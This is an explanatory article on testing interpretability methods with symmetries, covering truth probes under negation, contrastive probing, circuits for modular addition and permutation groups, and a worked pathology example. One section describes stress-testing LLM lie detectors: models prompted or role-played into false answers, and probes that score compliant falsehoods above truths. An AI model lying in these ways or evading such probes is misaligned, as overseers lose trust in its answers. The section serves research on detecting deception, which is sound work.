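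The same table shows why Haller and colleagues saw no drop in performance under negation. They retrained their probes on negated statements with reversed labels, and a probe that follows the basic claim can adapt by reversing its weights. They interpret the result as evidence that the representations are robust and that Levinstein and Herrmann had found a weakness of trained probes. But negation was supposed to test whether the score changes sign, and retraining removes that test. P(True), which cannot reverse its answers in this way, did get worse on negated statements.

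A better test is to train one probe on both affirmative and negated statements about some topics, then test it on both kinds about other topics. Across all four combinations of a true or false basic claim with or without "not", neither the claim's truth nor the presence of "not" predicts on its own whether the statement is true. A probe can therefore succeed only by combining the two or by finding a direction where the model has already combined them.

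Recent models register negation. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, averaged the difference in activations between 150 negated sentences and their affirmative counterparts, then added or subtracted this direction while a model translated other sentences. Across six models, adding the English direction inserted a negation in 48–100% of translations from English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, and subtracting it removed one in 77–99%. Random directions typically had no effect. The direction also affected negation expressed without the word "not". In 44 cases, a model had translated a Chinese negation with a word such as "unwilling", and subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68%. A truth probe's failure on negated statements is therefore unlikely to mean that the model did not register the negation, but the experiment did not test whether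 the models combine negation with the facts to represent truth.

### Training on the negation relation

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, turns the negation relation into a training objective. It needs no truth labels, so the people training the probe do not have to know which statements are true. For N statements, let xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ be the activations for statement i and its negation, and let p be the probe's probability. CCS minimises

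(1/N) Σ { [1 − p(xᵢ⁺) − p(xᵢ⁻)]² + min[p(xᵢ⁺), p(xᵢ⁻)]² }.

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, shrinks as the smaller probability approaches zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0 + 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25.

Many properties besides truth satisfy this objective. For example, a probe could return 1 for a statement and 0 for its negation if the pair mentions a bird, and the reverse if it does not. Its loss would be zero, but it would reveal nothing about truth. The same construction works for any yes-or-no property of a pair. Farquhar and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2023, which Schouten and colleagues describe as showing that for any CCS probe there is an arbitrary probe with identical loss. Requiring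 the probe to be linear rules out some of these properties but does not guarantee that it tracks truth. It might instead track what most people believe, or what a person mentioned in the text believes.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found that the negation relation contributes surprisingly little to the accuracy of CCS probes. They trained the probes on Llama-2-7B with a slightly modified confidence loss. On the five datasets where CCS worked well, average accuracy was 87–100% with both loss terms, 81–100% with the confidence loss alone and only 60–70% with the consistency loss alone. Ruling out the probe that always answers 0.5 did not fix the probes trained on consistency alone.

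Consistency is easy to achieve in directions where the activations hardly vary, because any statement and its negation will both score close to 0.5. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions with large variation, and in data made of contrasting pairs, the largest variation often comes from the contrast itself.

Schouten and Bloem therefore look for directions in which the two activations cancel relative to their size. Let X⁺ and X⁻ be tables with one row of activations per statement and per negation, after subtracting the average. For a direction n of length 1, they compare the squared size of the sums, ‖(X⁺ + X⁻)n‖², with that of the separate activations, ‖X⁺n‖² + ‖X⁻n‖². Expanding the first expression and subtracting the second leaves only the cross terms, so the best directions are solutions of

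(X⁺ᵀX⁻ + X⁻ᵀX⁺) n = λn

with the most negative λ. This is an eigenproblem, which standard software solves exactly, so the answer does not depend on a random starting point as it does in CCS.

For example, suppose a pair has the activations (3, 0.1, 1) and (−3, −0.1, 1). The first two entries each cancel, so the consistency loss is zero for either. The values of λ for the three entries are 2 × 3 × (−3) = −18, 2 × 0.1 × (−0.1) = −0.02 and 2 × 1 × 1 = 2. The first entry ranks first by a wide margin because its λ is the most negative. The second is consistent but negligible, and the third reflects something that the two statements share.

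The new method was about as accurate as CCS where CCS was reliable. Its main advantage is that it returns a ranked list of directions, which can reveal that the pairs differ in more than truth. On COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, the top direction predicted the right answer only 53% of the time. The most extreme examples showed that it was tracking sentiment. For instance, after a host serves dinner, "his guests went hungry" and "his guests were gracious" differ in both plausibility and pleasantness. The second direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs, but knowing to choose it requires labels or a close look at the examples.

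The method also helps with the dispute over negation. Schouten and Bloem applied it to Llama-2-7B, the model on which every probe of Bao and colleagues had failed, using all four kinds of statement in the Paris table for many cities. The first direction separated true statements from false ones, the second varied with the basic claim, and the third varied with the presence of "not". At least for cities, the probes therefore failed partly because of their training data, although Schouten and Bloem also read a later layer (16 instead of 12).

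### Lie detectors under stress

A probe can give the same result under paraphrase and the opposite result under negation without measuring truth. A language model usually assigns a higher probability to "Paris is in France" than to "Paris is in Japan", and a lower probability to "Paris is not in France" than to "Paris is not in Japan". A probe that measured only this probability could therefore pass both tests. To detect such a probe, a tester needs false statements to which the model assigns a high probability.

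von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built three datasets that set truth against another property:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains wrongly answered examples and a scoring rule that rewards false answers, so the model expects another false one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character with a false private belief, such as "Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13", but does not tell the model to express it.
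- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the false one, "[11]", follows it.

They also collected 8,916 responses from three models, half of them from models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly as an ordinary assistant, so the false answers contradict answers it can give outside the role. In the "own prompt" test, true answers follow the assistant's prompt and false ones follow the character's, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The "shared prompt" test removes this cue by placing both answers after the character's prompt. The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

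| Probe's training data | Own prompt | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and negated facts, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Facts and negated facts, in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
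| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Training on negated statements protected the first two probes from the likelihood confounder but not from compliance. Their AUCs of 0.070 and 0.105 are far below chance, so they consistently scored false answers that followed the instructions above true answers that did not. Paraphrasing would not have revealed this, because a paraphrase normally changes neither the truth of an answer nor whether it follows the instructions. The compliance test is deliberately extreme. It shows which property the probes track when truth and compliance conflict, but not how often they conflict in ordinary use.

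The new probe learned from the same kinds of statement as the second one, plus questions with instructions to give the wrong answer. Its perfect scores for likelihood and compliance are therefore unsurprising, because its training data already included cases where each property conflicted with truth. The results with characters are better evidence, because the training data included no characters. In both of those tests, the probe's AUC was at least 0.900 on all three models.

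A low score on the shared-prompt test may or may not be a fault, depending on what the probe should measure. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if the statement fits the character the model is playing. A probe that tracked the character's beliefs would fail this test but could still describe something real in the model.

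The three confounder datasets also do not test for every property other than truth that a probe might detect. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe had a nearly perfect AUC on all three datasets, but an AUC of only 0.171 when true and false answers shared the character's prompt.

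## When rival explanations fit the same symmetry

When a probe is tested on ordinary language, the tester can never list every property it might track instead of truth. Small mathematical tasks largely remove this uncertainty, because mathematicians know all the symmetries of these tasks and a computer can check every possible input. If a symmetry alone could ever identify the right explanation, it should do so in these tasks.

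The standard task is to combine two elements of a group. In arithmetic modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2, because counting returns to 0 after 6. A network receives a pair (a, b) and has to choose the answer from all the elements of the group. Researchers train it on some of the pairs and test it on the rest. In modular addition, adding s to a and t to b adds s + t to the answer, and swapping a and b leaves the answer the same. Nobody knows in advance how the trained network finds the answer, as they would if the mechanism had been planted.

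### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. They found that it represents numbers as points on a circle. For a modulus p and a whole number k, called the frequency, the number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p. The network then adds the angles, using identities such as

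cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

Finally, it gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. Modulo 7 with k = 1, each number is 51.4° further round the circle than the last, so 5 and 4 are at 257.1° and 205.7°. These angles add up to 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2.

At a single frequency, some wrong answers score nearly as well as the right one. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies, whose peaks coincide only at the right answer. This sum explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Nanda and colleagues also found that removing any one of the five frequencies from those scores greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%.

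The task's symmetry cannot explain why the network uses those five frequencies. When p is prime, multiplying both inputs by the same nonzero number also multiplies the answer by that number, and this symmetry can turn any frequency into any other. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the features that emerge to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights give some features a head start.

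### Two algorithms with the same answers

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks modulo 59 and found a second algorithm, which they call Pizza, naming the first one Clock. Pizza uses the same circle but averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average of the points for 5 and 4 lies at 231.4°, and doubling this angle gives 462.9°, again the position of 2. Clock has to multiply its inputs, whereas Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute.

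The two algorithms give candidate c these scores:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in Pizza is the length of the averaged vector, which is small when the two points are nearly opposite. Modulo 7 with k = 1, Pizza gives the correct answer a score of 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, which has the same answer. Clock scores it 1 in both cases. Networks using either algorithm can answer every question correctly by combining several frequencies.

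To distinguish the algorithms, Zhong and colleagues compared the gradients of a score with respect to the two input points. Pizza uses only the sum of the points, so its two gradients are identical. In Clock, the gradient for a is directed towards c − b, the value of a that would make c correct, and the gradient for b is directed towards c − a. For 5 + 4 and c = 2, these directions are 51.4° apart, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.62. The average similarity was 0.99 in a transformer with constant attention and 0.33 in an ordinary one. An exact Clock would average 0 over all inputs, so the ordinary transformer matches the formula only roughly.

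A test of the swap symmetry would not have revealed this difference, because a gradient map could pass it on both networks. The symmetry requires the gradient for the first input of (a, b) to equal the gradient for the second input of (b, a), which is true of both algorithms. The gradients for the two inputs of a single pair can still differ.

A different symmetry separates the algorithms if the tester looks at the scores and not just the top answer. Replacing (5, 4) with (6, 3) keeps the sum the same, so Clock's scores stay the same but Pizza's change. Zhong and colleagues' second measure, distance irrelevance, uses this contrast. It divides the variation in the correct answer's score among pairs with the same a − b by the variation among all pairs. The ratio was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one. A low ratio is evidence against Clock but does not establish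 Pizza, since other algorithms could also depend on a − b. Stronger evidence for Pizza came from isolating one frequency at a time. Pizza's formula then explained 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, compared with 75% for Clock's.

Many networks fit neither the Clock nor the Pizza description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers met a strict criterion for placing numbers on circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and some may combine the two algorithms.

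McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. Each neuron responds to a set of candidate answers, and several neurons together single out the candidate their sets share. Similarly, a number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. The neurons' sets are only approximate, but neurons from Clock and Pizza networks look alike once their frequencies are rescaled. The two explanations therefore describe the same way of narrowing down the answer but different ways of combining the inputs.

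### Matrices or cosets

The dispute over permutations was sharper, because two teams studied the same task and architecture and reached different conclusions. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form a group called S₅. The product ab means applying b first and then a, and changing the order can change the result.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the networks use representations. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements, ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The network would then score each candidate c by the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹) (the sum of its diagonal entries), which is largest when c = ab. The rotations in modular addition are a special case.

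Their main network used the standard representation, which assigns each permutation a 4 × 4 matrix, and the sign representation, which assigns it 1 or −1 depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. Together, these explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores and nearly all of the variance in the input embeddings. Removing the part of the hidden activations that matched ρ(ab), the standard representation's matrix for ab, raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55. But the explanation did not cover how the ReLU neurons multiplied the matrices.

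*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu et al., 2023) found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign of a permutation. Instead, nearly all the neurons in its 128 S₅ networks responded to cosets, which are equal-sized sets that divide up a group. For example, the permutations that send object 1 to place 5 form a coset.

A neuron can detect whether ab sends object 1 to place 5 by subtracting one number from another. Permutation b sends object 1 to some place k, so ab sends it to place 5 only if a sends k to 5. Suppose the five possible values of k have the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron takes the number for k and subtracts the number for the place that a sends to 5. The result is zero exactly when the two places match. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of object and destination, and together they identify the permutation.

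Stander and colleagues tested this account with interventions. Reversing the signs of both contributions left accuracy at 100%, while reversing only one reduced it to 0%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss. This is expected if the networks need to distinguish zero from everything else, because ReLU also turns negative totals into zero. They argue that the matrix account does not predict this result.

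The output scores could not settle the dispute because the two accounts predict the same scores up to a constant. For the standard representation, the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹) is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus 1. The coset account scores c by how many of the 25 tests ab and c both pass, which is the same number without subtracting 1. That count is 5 for the right answer and 3 for a permutation that differs from it by one swap. The ablation could not settle the dispute either, because the 25 tests span 17 dimensions, the 16 of the standard representation plus a constant, so removing that representation would also disable a coset circuit.

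### A proof that covers half the networks

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues combined the two accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024). The standard matrices permute five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, much as the symmetries of a tetrahedron permute its corners. Each neuron uses a pair of these vectors, so the smallest complete circuit has 25 neurons. Such a neuron both combines the entries of one representation and responds to cosets, so both earlier teams had found real properties of individual neurons, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. For example, the coset account specifies when a neuron's total should be zero but not what it should be otherwise, and it leaves out the output bias.

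Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not fit the coset explanation, and got results in the same direction. Passing those tests was therefore weak evidence for the coset explanation, although failing them could have been strong evidence against it.

To get stronger evidence, Wu and colleagues turned each explanation into a proof of accuracy. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates the margin by which the right answer outscores every other answer. It then calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the margin exceeds this limit, the real network must be right. In the unified account, the idealised scores depend only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, so the margin is the same for all 14,400 input pairs and the program has to calculate it only once.

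They trained 100 networks on S₅. The unified explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, with an average guarantee of 50.4% across all 100. Its proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to test every pair. The proof based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network, though this may partly reflect overly cautious steps in the proof. Many of the networks without a useful guarantee departed from the unified explanation, for example by lacking some of the vector pairs. But all the networks had both neuron properties that the earlier teams had reported, so checking for those properties would not have revealed these departures.

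### How far the symmetry narrows the choice

Before training any network, Jeong, Kim and Hwang calculated what the symmetry of such a task allows in *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026). If g and h are any two permutations, replacing a with ga and b with bh changes the answer from ab to gabh. The researchers looked for subspaces of the 120-dimensional input space that respect this symmetry on both sides, and proved that each is a combination of complete irreducible representations, the basic representations from which all others are built. S₅ has seven of these, so only 2⁷ = 128 of the infinitely many subspaces respect the symmetry.

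The subspace must also distinguish all the permutations and be as small as possible. This leaves two candidates with 16 dimensions each, one from the standard representation and one from the standard representation multiplied by the sign. The symmetry and these two requirements are not enough to choose between them.

In all 20 ordinary training runs, the network learned the standard representation. Jeong and colleagues leave the reason open, but Wu and colleagues' work suggests that circuit size could explain it, since the smallest circuit needs 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other. A random network starts with about 13% of its embeddings' squared size in each candidate subspace. Raising the other representation's starting share to 18% was enough to make the network learn it instead in all five runs.

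Interventions provided good evidence that the chosen subspace matters. Restricting a network to it from the start cut the median time to reach 95% test accuracy from 64,050 training steps to 150. A network restricted to a random subspace of the same size could not fit its training data. Rotating the embeddings towards the chosen subspace partway through ordinary training made learning 2.4 times as fast, compared with 1.1 times for an equal rotation towards a random subspace.

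These experiments show which information the network needs, but not how its neurons process it. A coset basis with only five dimensions failed, but a completed one with 17 dimensions worked as well as the standard representation, as expected if the two accounts describe nearly the same subspace. Solutions other than the symmetric one also work. Eight of the 20 ordinary runs generalised fully even though they finished with only 33–57% of their embeddings' squared norm in the chosen subspace.

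### Defining interpretability by symmetry

Barbiero and colleagues give symmetry a larger role, arguing that any usable definition of interpretability must consist of symmetries. Their four symmetries, two of which came up earlier, are:

1. **Inference equivariance.** The user's predictions match the model's translated outputs.
2. **Information invariance.** Compressing the input into a simpler form keeps everything relevant to the answer.
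3. **Concept-closure invariance.** Translating a concept into the user's vocabulary does not change which objects it covers. "Black" can become "noir", but not "un".
4. **Structural invariance.** The model has a form that the user can reason about, such as a linear formula for someone who can reason only in linear terms.

Because these symmetries concern the user, a model could satisfy them without respecting any input symmetry, and vice versa.

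Clock and Pizza are a difficult case for the proposal. Anyone who can add modulo 59 can predict every answer from either network, so both satisfy the first symmetry. The position paper accepts that predicting outputs is not enough and introduces structural invariance to address this. But a mathematician can reason about both formulas, so structural invariance does not determine which one a particular network uses. Wu and colleagues' 100 networks pose a similar problem, since they share an architecture and a task, yet the same explanation fits only about half of them. The four symmetries may describe what makes a model understandable to someone, but they do not establish that an explanation of a trained network is true.

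The proposal is more convincing about how to reduce the computation that checks require. Barbiero and colleagues point out that testing the first symmetry on every input quickly becomes impossible, and they use the second to reduce the work. Symmetry also reduced the work in Wu and colleagues' proof, where they calculated one margin instead of 14,400. The total time fell only by a factor of three, partly because the program still had to compare the idealised network with the real one.

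Barbiero and colleagues also allow more symmetries. One candidate would require that changing a variable in the explanation has the same effect as making the matching change inside the network, which would distinguish Clock from Pizza. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, setting the first point to zero would reduce all of Clock's scores to zero, while Pizza's average would point towards 4 and give the answer 4 + 4 = 1. This requirement would have the same form as inference equivariance, but a tester could check it only by intervening on the network or proving how it would respond.

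## A complete test from start to verdict

The example in this section is invented, including all its numbers. A network labels microscope images of single cells as malignant or benign. A tester has a concept vector that is supposed to represent "irregular nucleus", meaning a nucleus with a notched or lobed outline. The test rotates and mirrors each square image to produce eight versions: the original, three rotations (by 90, 180 and 270 degrees) and four reflections.

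### Fixing the expectations

Cells on a slide have no correct orientation. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (Veeling, Linmans and colleagues, 2018) describes a network built on the observation that tissue images are symmetric under rotation and reflection. These operations are exact, but a slide scanner might smear every image slightly from left to right, and a quarter turn would make the smear vertical. To check for such differences, the tester trains a classifier to tell turned images from unturned ones. The classifier does no better than chance, so the tester accepts the transformation.

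The tester then writes down the expected responses. The malignancy score and the "irregular nucleus" score should stay the same. A score for "notch on the left" should change, because a clockwise quarter turn moves the notch to the top.

Real networks rarely give exactly equal scores, so a test for exact equality would fail almost every method if it used enough images and pass almost every method if it used too few. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend equivalence testing instead. The researcher chooses the largest difference too small to matter, and concludes that two conditions are equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that limit. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, advises setting the limit in advance.

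Here the tester measures the relative change

c = average |s(gx) − s(x)| / average |s(x′) − s(x)|,

where s is the concept score and x′ is a different image. Taking absolute values matters, because large rises and falls could otherwise cancel out. A value of 0 means that the score never changes, and 1 means that turning an image changes the score as much as replacing the image. The tester sets the limit at 0.15, because in a pilot study a change of that size moved about one nucleus in 20 across the cutoff for "irregular". Since c cannot be negative, only the upper end of the interval matters.

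### Checking the network and fitting the vector

The tester starts with 212 images. For 12 of them, rotating the image changes the malignancy score by more than a preset amount, so the main test uses the other 200 (94%).

The tester next chooses a middle layer that is equivariant but not invariant, so a vector could fail the test there. The relative change in the activations at this layer is 0.40, and linear maps predict the activations of turned images with an R² of 0.95 on new images. At the last layer before the output, the relative change is only 0.03, so almost any vector would pass.

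Pathology networks differ enough to make this measurement necessary. In *Are the Latent Representations of Foundation Models for Pathology Invariant to Rotation?*, Elphick, Turajlic and Yang (2024) rotated tissue images in steps of 15° and compared the final activations of 12 networks. On average, an image kept between 53% and 85% of its ten nearest neighbours, depending on the network. One network kept the most neighbours, but a different network's activations changed least by cosine distance.

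The tester fits the vector on 600 other images, half of which pathologists labelled irregular. The vector is the average activation for irregular nuclei minus the average for smooth ones. For a measured quantity such as nucleus area, the tester could instead fit a regression concept vector, as in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (2019).

The choice of examples affects the vector. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) held the concept examples fixed and varied the random images used for comparison. The vector's variance fell roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random images. For a given amount of computing, subtracting averages gave the most stable vectors. In the invented example, refitting on different images gives a relative change of 0.05, well below the limit.

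### Running the test

The tester used quarter turns to choose the layer and therefore holds out the reflections until every other choice is final. The table gives the results, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Check | Result | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Relative change, quarter turns | 0.09 (0.08–0.10) | Interval below 0.15 |
| The same for random directions | 0.40 | Clearly higher than for the vector |
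| AUC for detecting irregular nuclei | 0.94, against at most 0.81 in 20 random networks | Higher than in every random network |
| Separation score, matched edits | 0.96 (0.94–0.98) | Interval above 0.90 |
| Effect on the malignancy score of moving along the vector | 0.8, against 0.1 for random directions | Clearly higher than for random directions |
| Relative change, reflections | 0.12 (0.10–0.14) | Interval below 0.15 |

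Twenty random networks are just enough to reach significance at the conventional 0.05 level. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that the smallest p-value they allow is 1/21, or about 0.048.

A quarter turn moves nearly every pixel, while redrawing an outline changes only a few, so the tester turns both copies to keep the edits matched. An image editor redraws the nucleus's smooth outline as it was in one copy and adds notches to it in the other. Both copies have been turned and redrawn, but only the second has an irregular nucleus. The tester also confirms that the notches change the network's activations.

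The reflections pass, but with fewer images the result would have been inconclusive. If c has a standard deviation of 0.14 across images, the interval for 200 images is 0.104–0.136. For 50 images with the same average, it is 0.087–0.153, which crosses the limit, so more images would be needed to pass or fail the vector.

A good average can also hide bad cases. In this example, six of the 200 images have a relative change above 0.5, and the tester should look at them individually.

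### Counting the images

The tester also measures how accurately the concept score identifies irregular nuclei across all eight versions of each image. The 200 images give 1,600 verdicts, and 90% are correct. The verdicts are not independent, because a nucleus that is hard to judge in one orientation is usually hard to judge in the others.

The design effect measures how much this matters. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the formula for animals sampled in herds:

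D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ,

where b is the number of observations per group and ρ is the correlation within groups. With eight versions and a correlation of 0.6, D = 1 + 7 × 0.6 = 5.2. The 1,600 verdicts are worth about 1,600/5.2 = 308 independent ones. The 95% interval for accuracy is therefore about 86.6–93.4%, not the 88.5–91.5% that a calculation ignoring the orbits would give.

A perfectly invariant score gives the same verdict on all eight versions, so the correlation is 1 and the effective sample size is 200. The extra versions are needed to test invariance, but they don't make the accuracy estimate more precise.

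Corrections of this size occur in practice. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) analysed a mathematics benchmark of 250 questions, each in ten languages. Allowing for the repeated questions made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between scores on versions of the same question.

An interval for a statistic like the separation score is easier to get by resampling than from a formula, because each distance enters many comparisons. The tester repeatedly draws 200 images at random with replacement, keeps all versions of each one, and recalculates the statistic. The middle 90% of the recalculated values gives the interval. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* repeats this kind of procedure 1,000 times, drawing whole animals and keeping all their test results. If the 200 images came from only 40 patients, the tester should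 draw patients instead.

The same grouping applies when splitting data for training and testing. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) kept each original text and every text derived from it in the same split, so that a probe could not succeed by recognising the topic.

### Tracing a failure to its source

Software testers face a similar problem when a program violates a metamorphic relation. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) notes that the program may be faulty or the relation may not apply to that input, and that people still have to work out which by hand. More things can go wrong in a symmetry test. The tester can go down this table and stop at the first row that fits, although a test can have more than one fault.

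| Pattern of results | Most likely fault | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologists label the transformed image differently, or a classifier detects traces of the transformation | Transformation | Drop the affected images or match their processing |
| The labels agree, but the network's output changes | Model | Expect a faithful explanation to reflect the change |
| The output is stable, but no linear map predicts the new activations, and a vector refitted on transformed images also fails | Layer | Try another layer |
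| A refitted vector works, but the original vector's scores change | Method | Refit on more examples, or more varied ones |
| The concept scores are stable, but a summary of them changes | Score | Use a summary without a sharp cutoff |
| The scores are stable, but they also ignore edits that the network responds to | Method | Reject the vector as insensitive |

The second row reverses the usual reading of the test. Suppose another network, trained without rotated images, gives a substantially different malignancy score after a quarter turn. Smoothing an irregular outline lowers that score by 2.0 before the turn but by only 0.3 after it, and the activations at the chosen layer respond just as weakly after the turn. The network has largely stopped responding to irregular outlines. If one method's concept score falls from 1.8 to 0.4 after the turn and another's stays at 1.8, the first method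 describes the network correctly, even though the second has the better symmetry score.

A fault in the score is easy to mistake for a fault in the vector. TCAV, the kind of importance score that ACE uses, counts the images whose class score would rise with the concept, however small the effect. If the effect is 0.01 for an image and −0.01 for its rotated copy, TCAV counts the image but not the copy, although both effects are negligible.

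More data may not help. Wenkmann and Garreau found that TCAV scores often stayed unstable even as the vectors stabilized, probably because of images with effects close to zero. They recommend dividing the examples among several vectors and averaging the resulting scores. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) object that this makes each vector noisier. They prefer to fit one vector on all the examples and replace the all-or-nothing vote with Φ(αS), where S is the effect, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets how sharply the vote changes. With α = 10, the two votes become 0.54 and 0.46. This is the more direct remedy for a symmetry test, because a tiny change in the effect can then cause only a small change in the vote.

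### Why a failure is stronger evidence than a pass

Suppose 95% of sound methods pass the symmetry test and 60% of unsound ones do too, many because they respond to very little. A pass then multiplies the odds that a method is sound by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, and a failure multiplies them by 0.05/0.40, or 1/8.

Doctors use the same calculation to interpret diagnostic tests, and call these numbers likelihood ratios. *Data processing of qualitative results from an interlaboratory comparison* classifies a ratio between 0.1 and 0.2 as a moderate shift in probability, and a ratio between 2 and 5 as a small shift. The failure is therefore moderate evidence, and the pass is too weak to count as even a small shift.

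The next table starts from a 50% chance that the method is sound. Its last row adds the matched-edit control, assuming that among methods that have already passed the symmetry test, 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones also pass the control.

| Result | Sound methods | Unsound methods | Odds multiplied by | New probability of soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the symmetry test | 5% | 40% | 0.125 | 11% |
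| Passes the symmetry test | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 61% |
| Passes both tests | 85.5% | 12% | 7.1 | 88% |

The control adds so much because it catches methods that passed by being insensitive. A second symmetry usually adds less. Suppose that, among methods that passed the quarter turns, 98% of sound ones and 90% of unsound ones also pass the reflections. Passing the reflections then multiplies the odds that a method is sound by only 1.09. The reflections are still worth testing, mainly because a failure would divide those odds by 5.

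How strongly a failure counts against a method depends on whether the tester first checked that the network respects the symmetry. Suppose the tester skips that check, the network breaks the symmetry in 20% of tests, and sound methods correctly report the break each time. Sound methods then pass 0.8 × 95% = 76% of the time. If unsound methods still pass 60% of the time, a failure multiplies the odds that the method is sound by 0.24/0.40 = 0.6, instead of by 0.05/0.40 = 1/8.

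All these pass rates are assumptions. A tester can roughly estimate them by running the test on vectors with known faults, such as random directions or vectors fitted to the wrong concept.

### A truth probe that fails on negation

The same table works for language. For example, a truth probe's scores might hardly change when someone paraphrases a statement, but also keep the same sign when someone negates it.

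The tester first checks that each negation really reverses the truth value, then asks the model whether each statement is true. The answers may be wrong even if the activations contain the right information. Laubrock studied six base models and versions of them trained further as assistants. Probes could decode the truth of negated statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models did not use this information in their answers until they were trained further. A probe that changes sign correctly in such a base model will disagree with the model's answers, but this doesn't count against the probe as a measure of what the model represents.

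If the answers do change correctly, the next thing to check is the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated ones, the AUC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, then recovered in the middle layers. Someone who tested only layer 7 would have rejected a kind of probe that works well a few layers later.

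This also complicates Bao and colleagues' conclusion that such failures depend more on the model than on the probe. They read one layer per model, so some of the differences they found between models could come from how early each model computes the truth of a negated statement.

If the probe still fails at later layers, refitting it on both affirmative and negated statements can show whether its original training data caused the failure. If the probe ranks true and false statements correctly but gives them scores with the wrong sign, the only problem may be its cutoff.

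### What to report

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state their random baselines, their uncertainty and the scope of their claims. For a symmetry test, a report should give:

- the transformations, the estimated share of invalid items, and the response expected from each concept
- how much the output and the chosen layer changed, and how many inputs the tester left out as a result
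- how the tester fitted the method, and which transformations played no part in fitting or selecting it
- the tolerance, the reason for it, and confirmation that the tester set it beforehand
- the number of original inputs as well as the number of scores, with intervals that treat each orbit as one unit
- the results for random networks, random directions and matched edits, including any that failed
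- whether the claim is that the layer contains the concept or that the network uses it, and which other explanations remain possible
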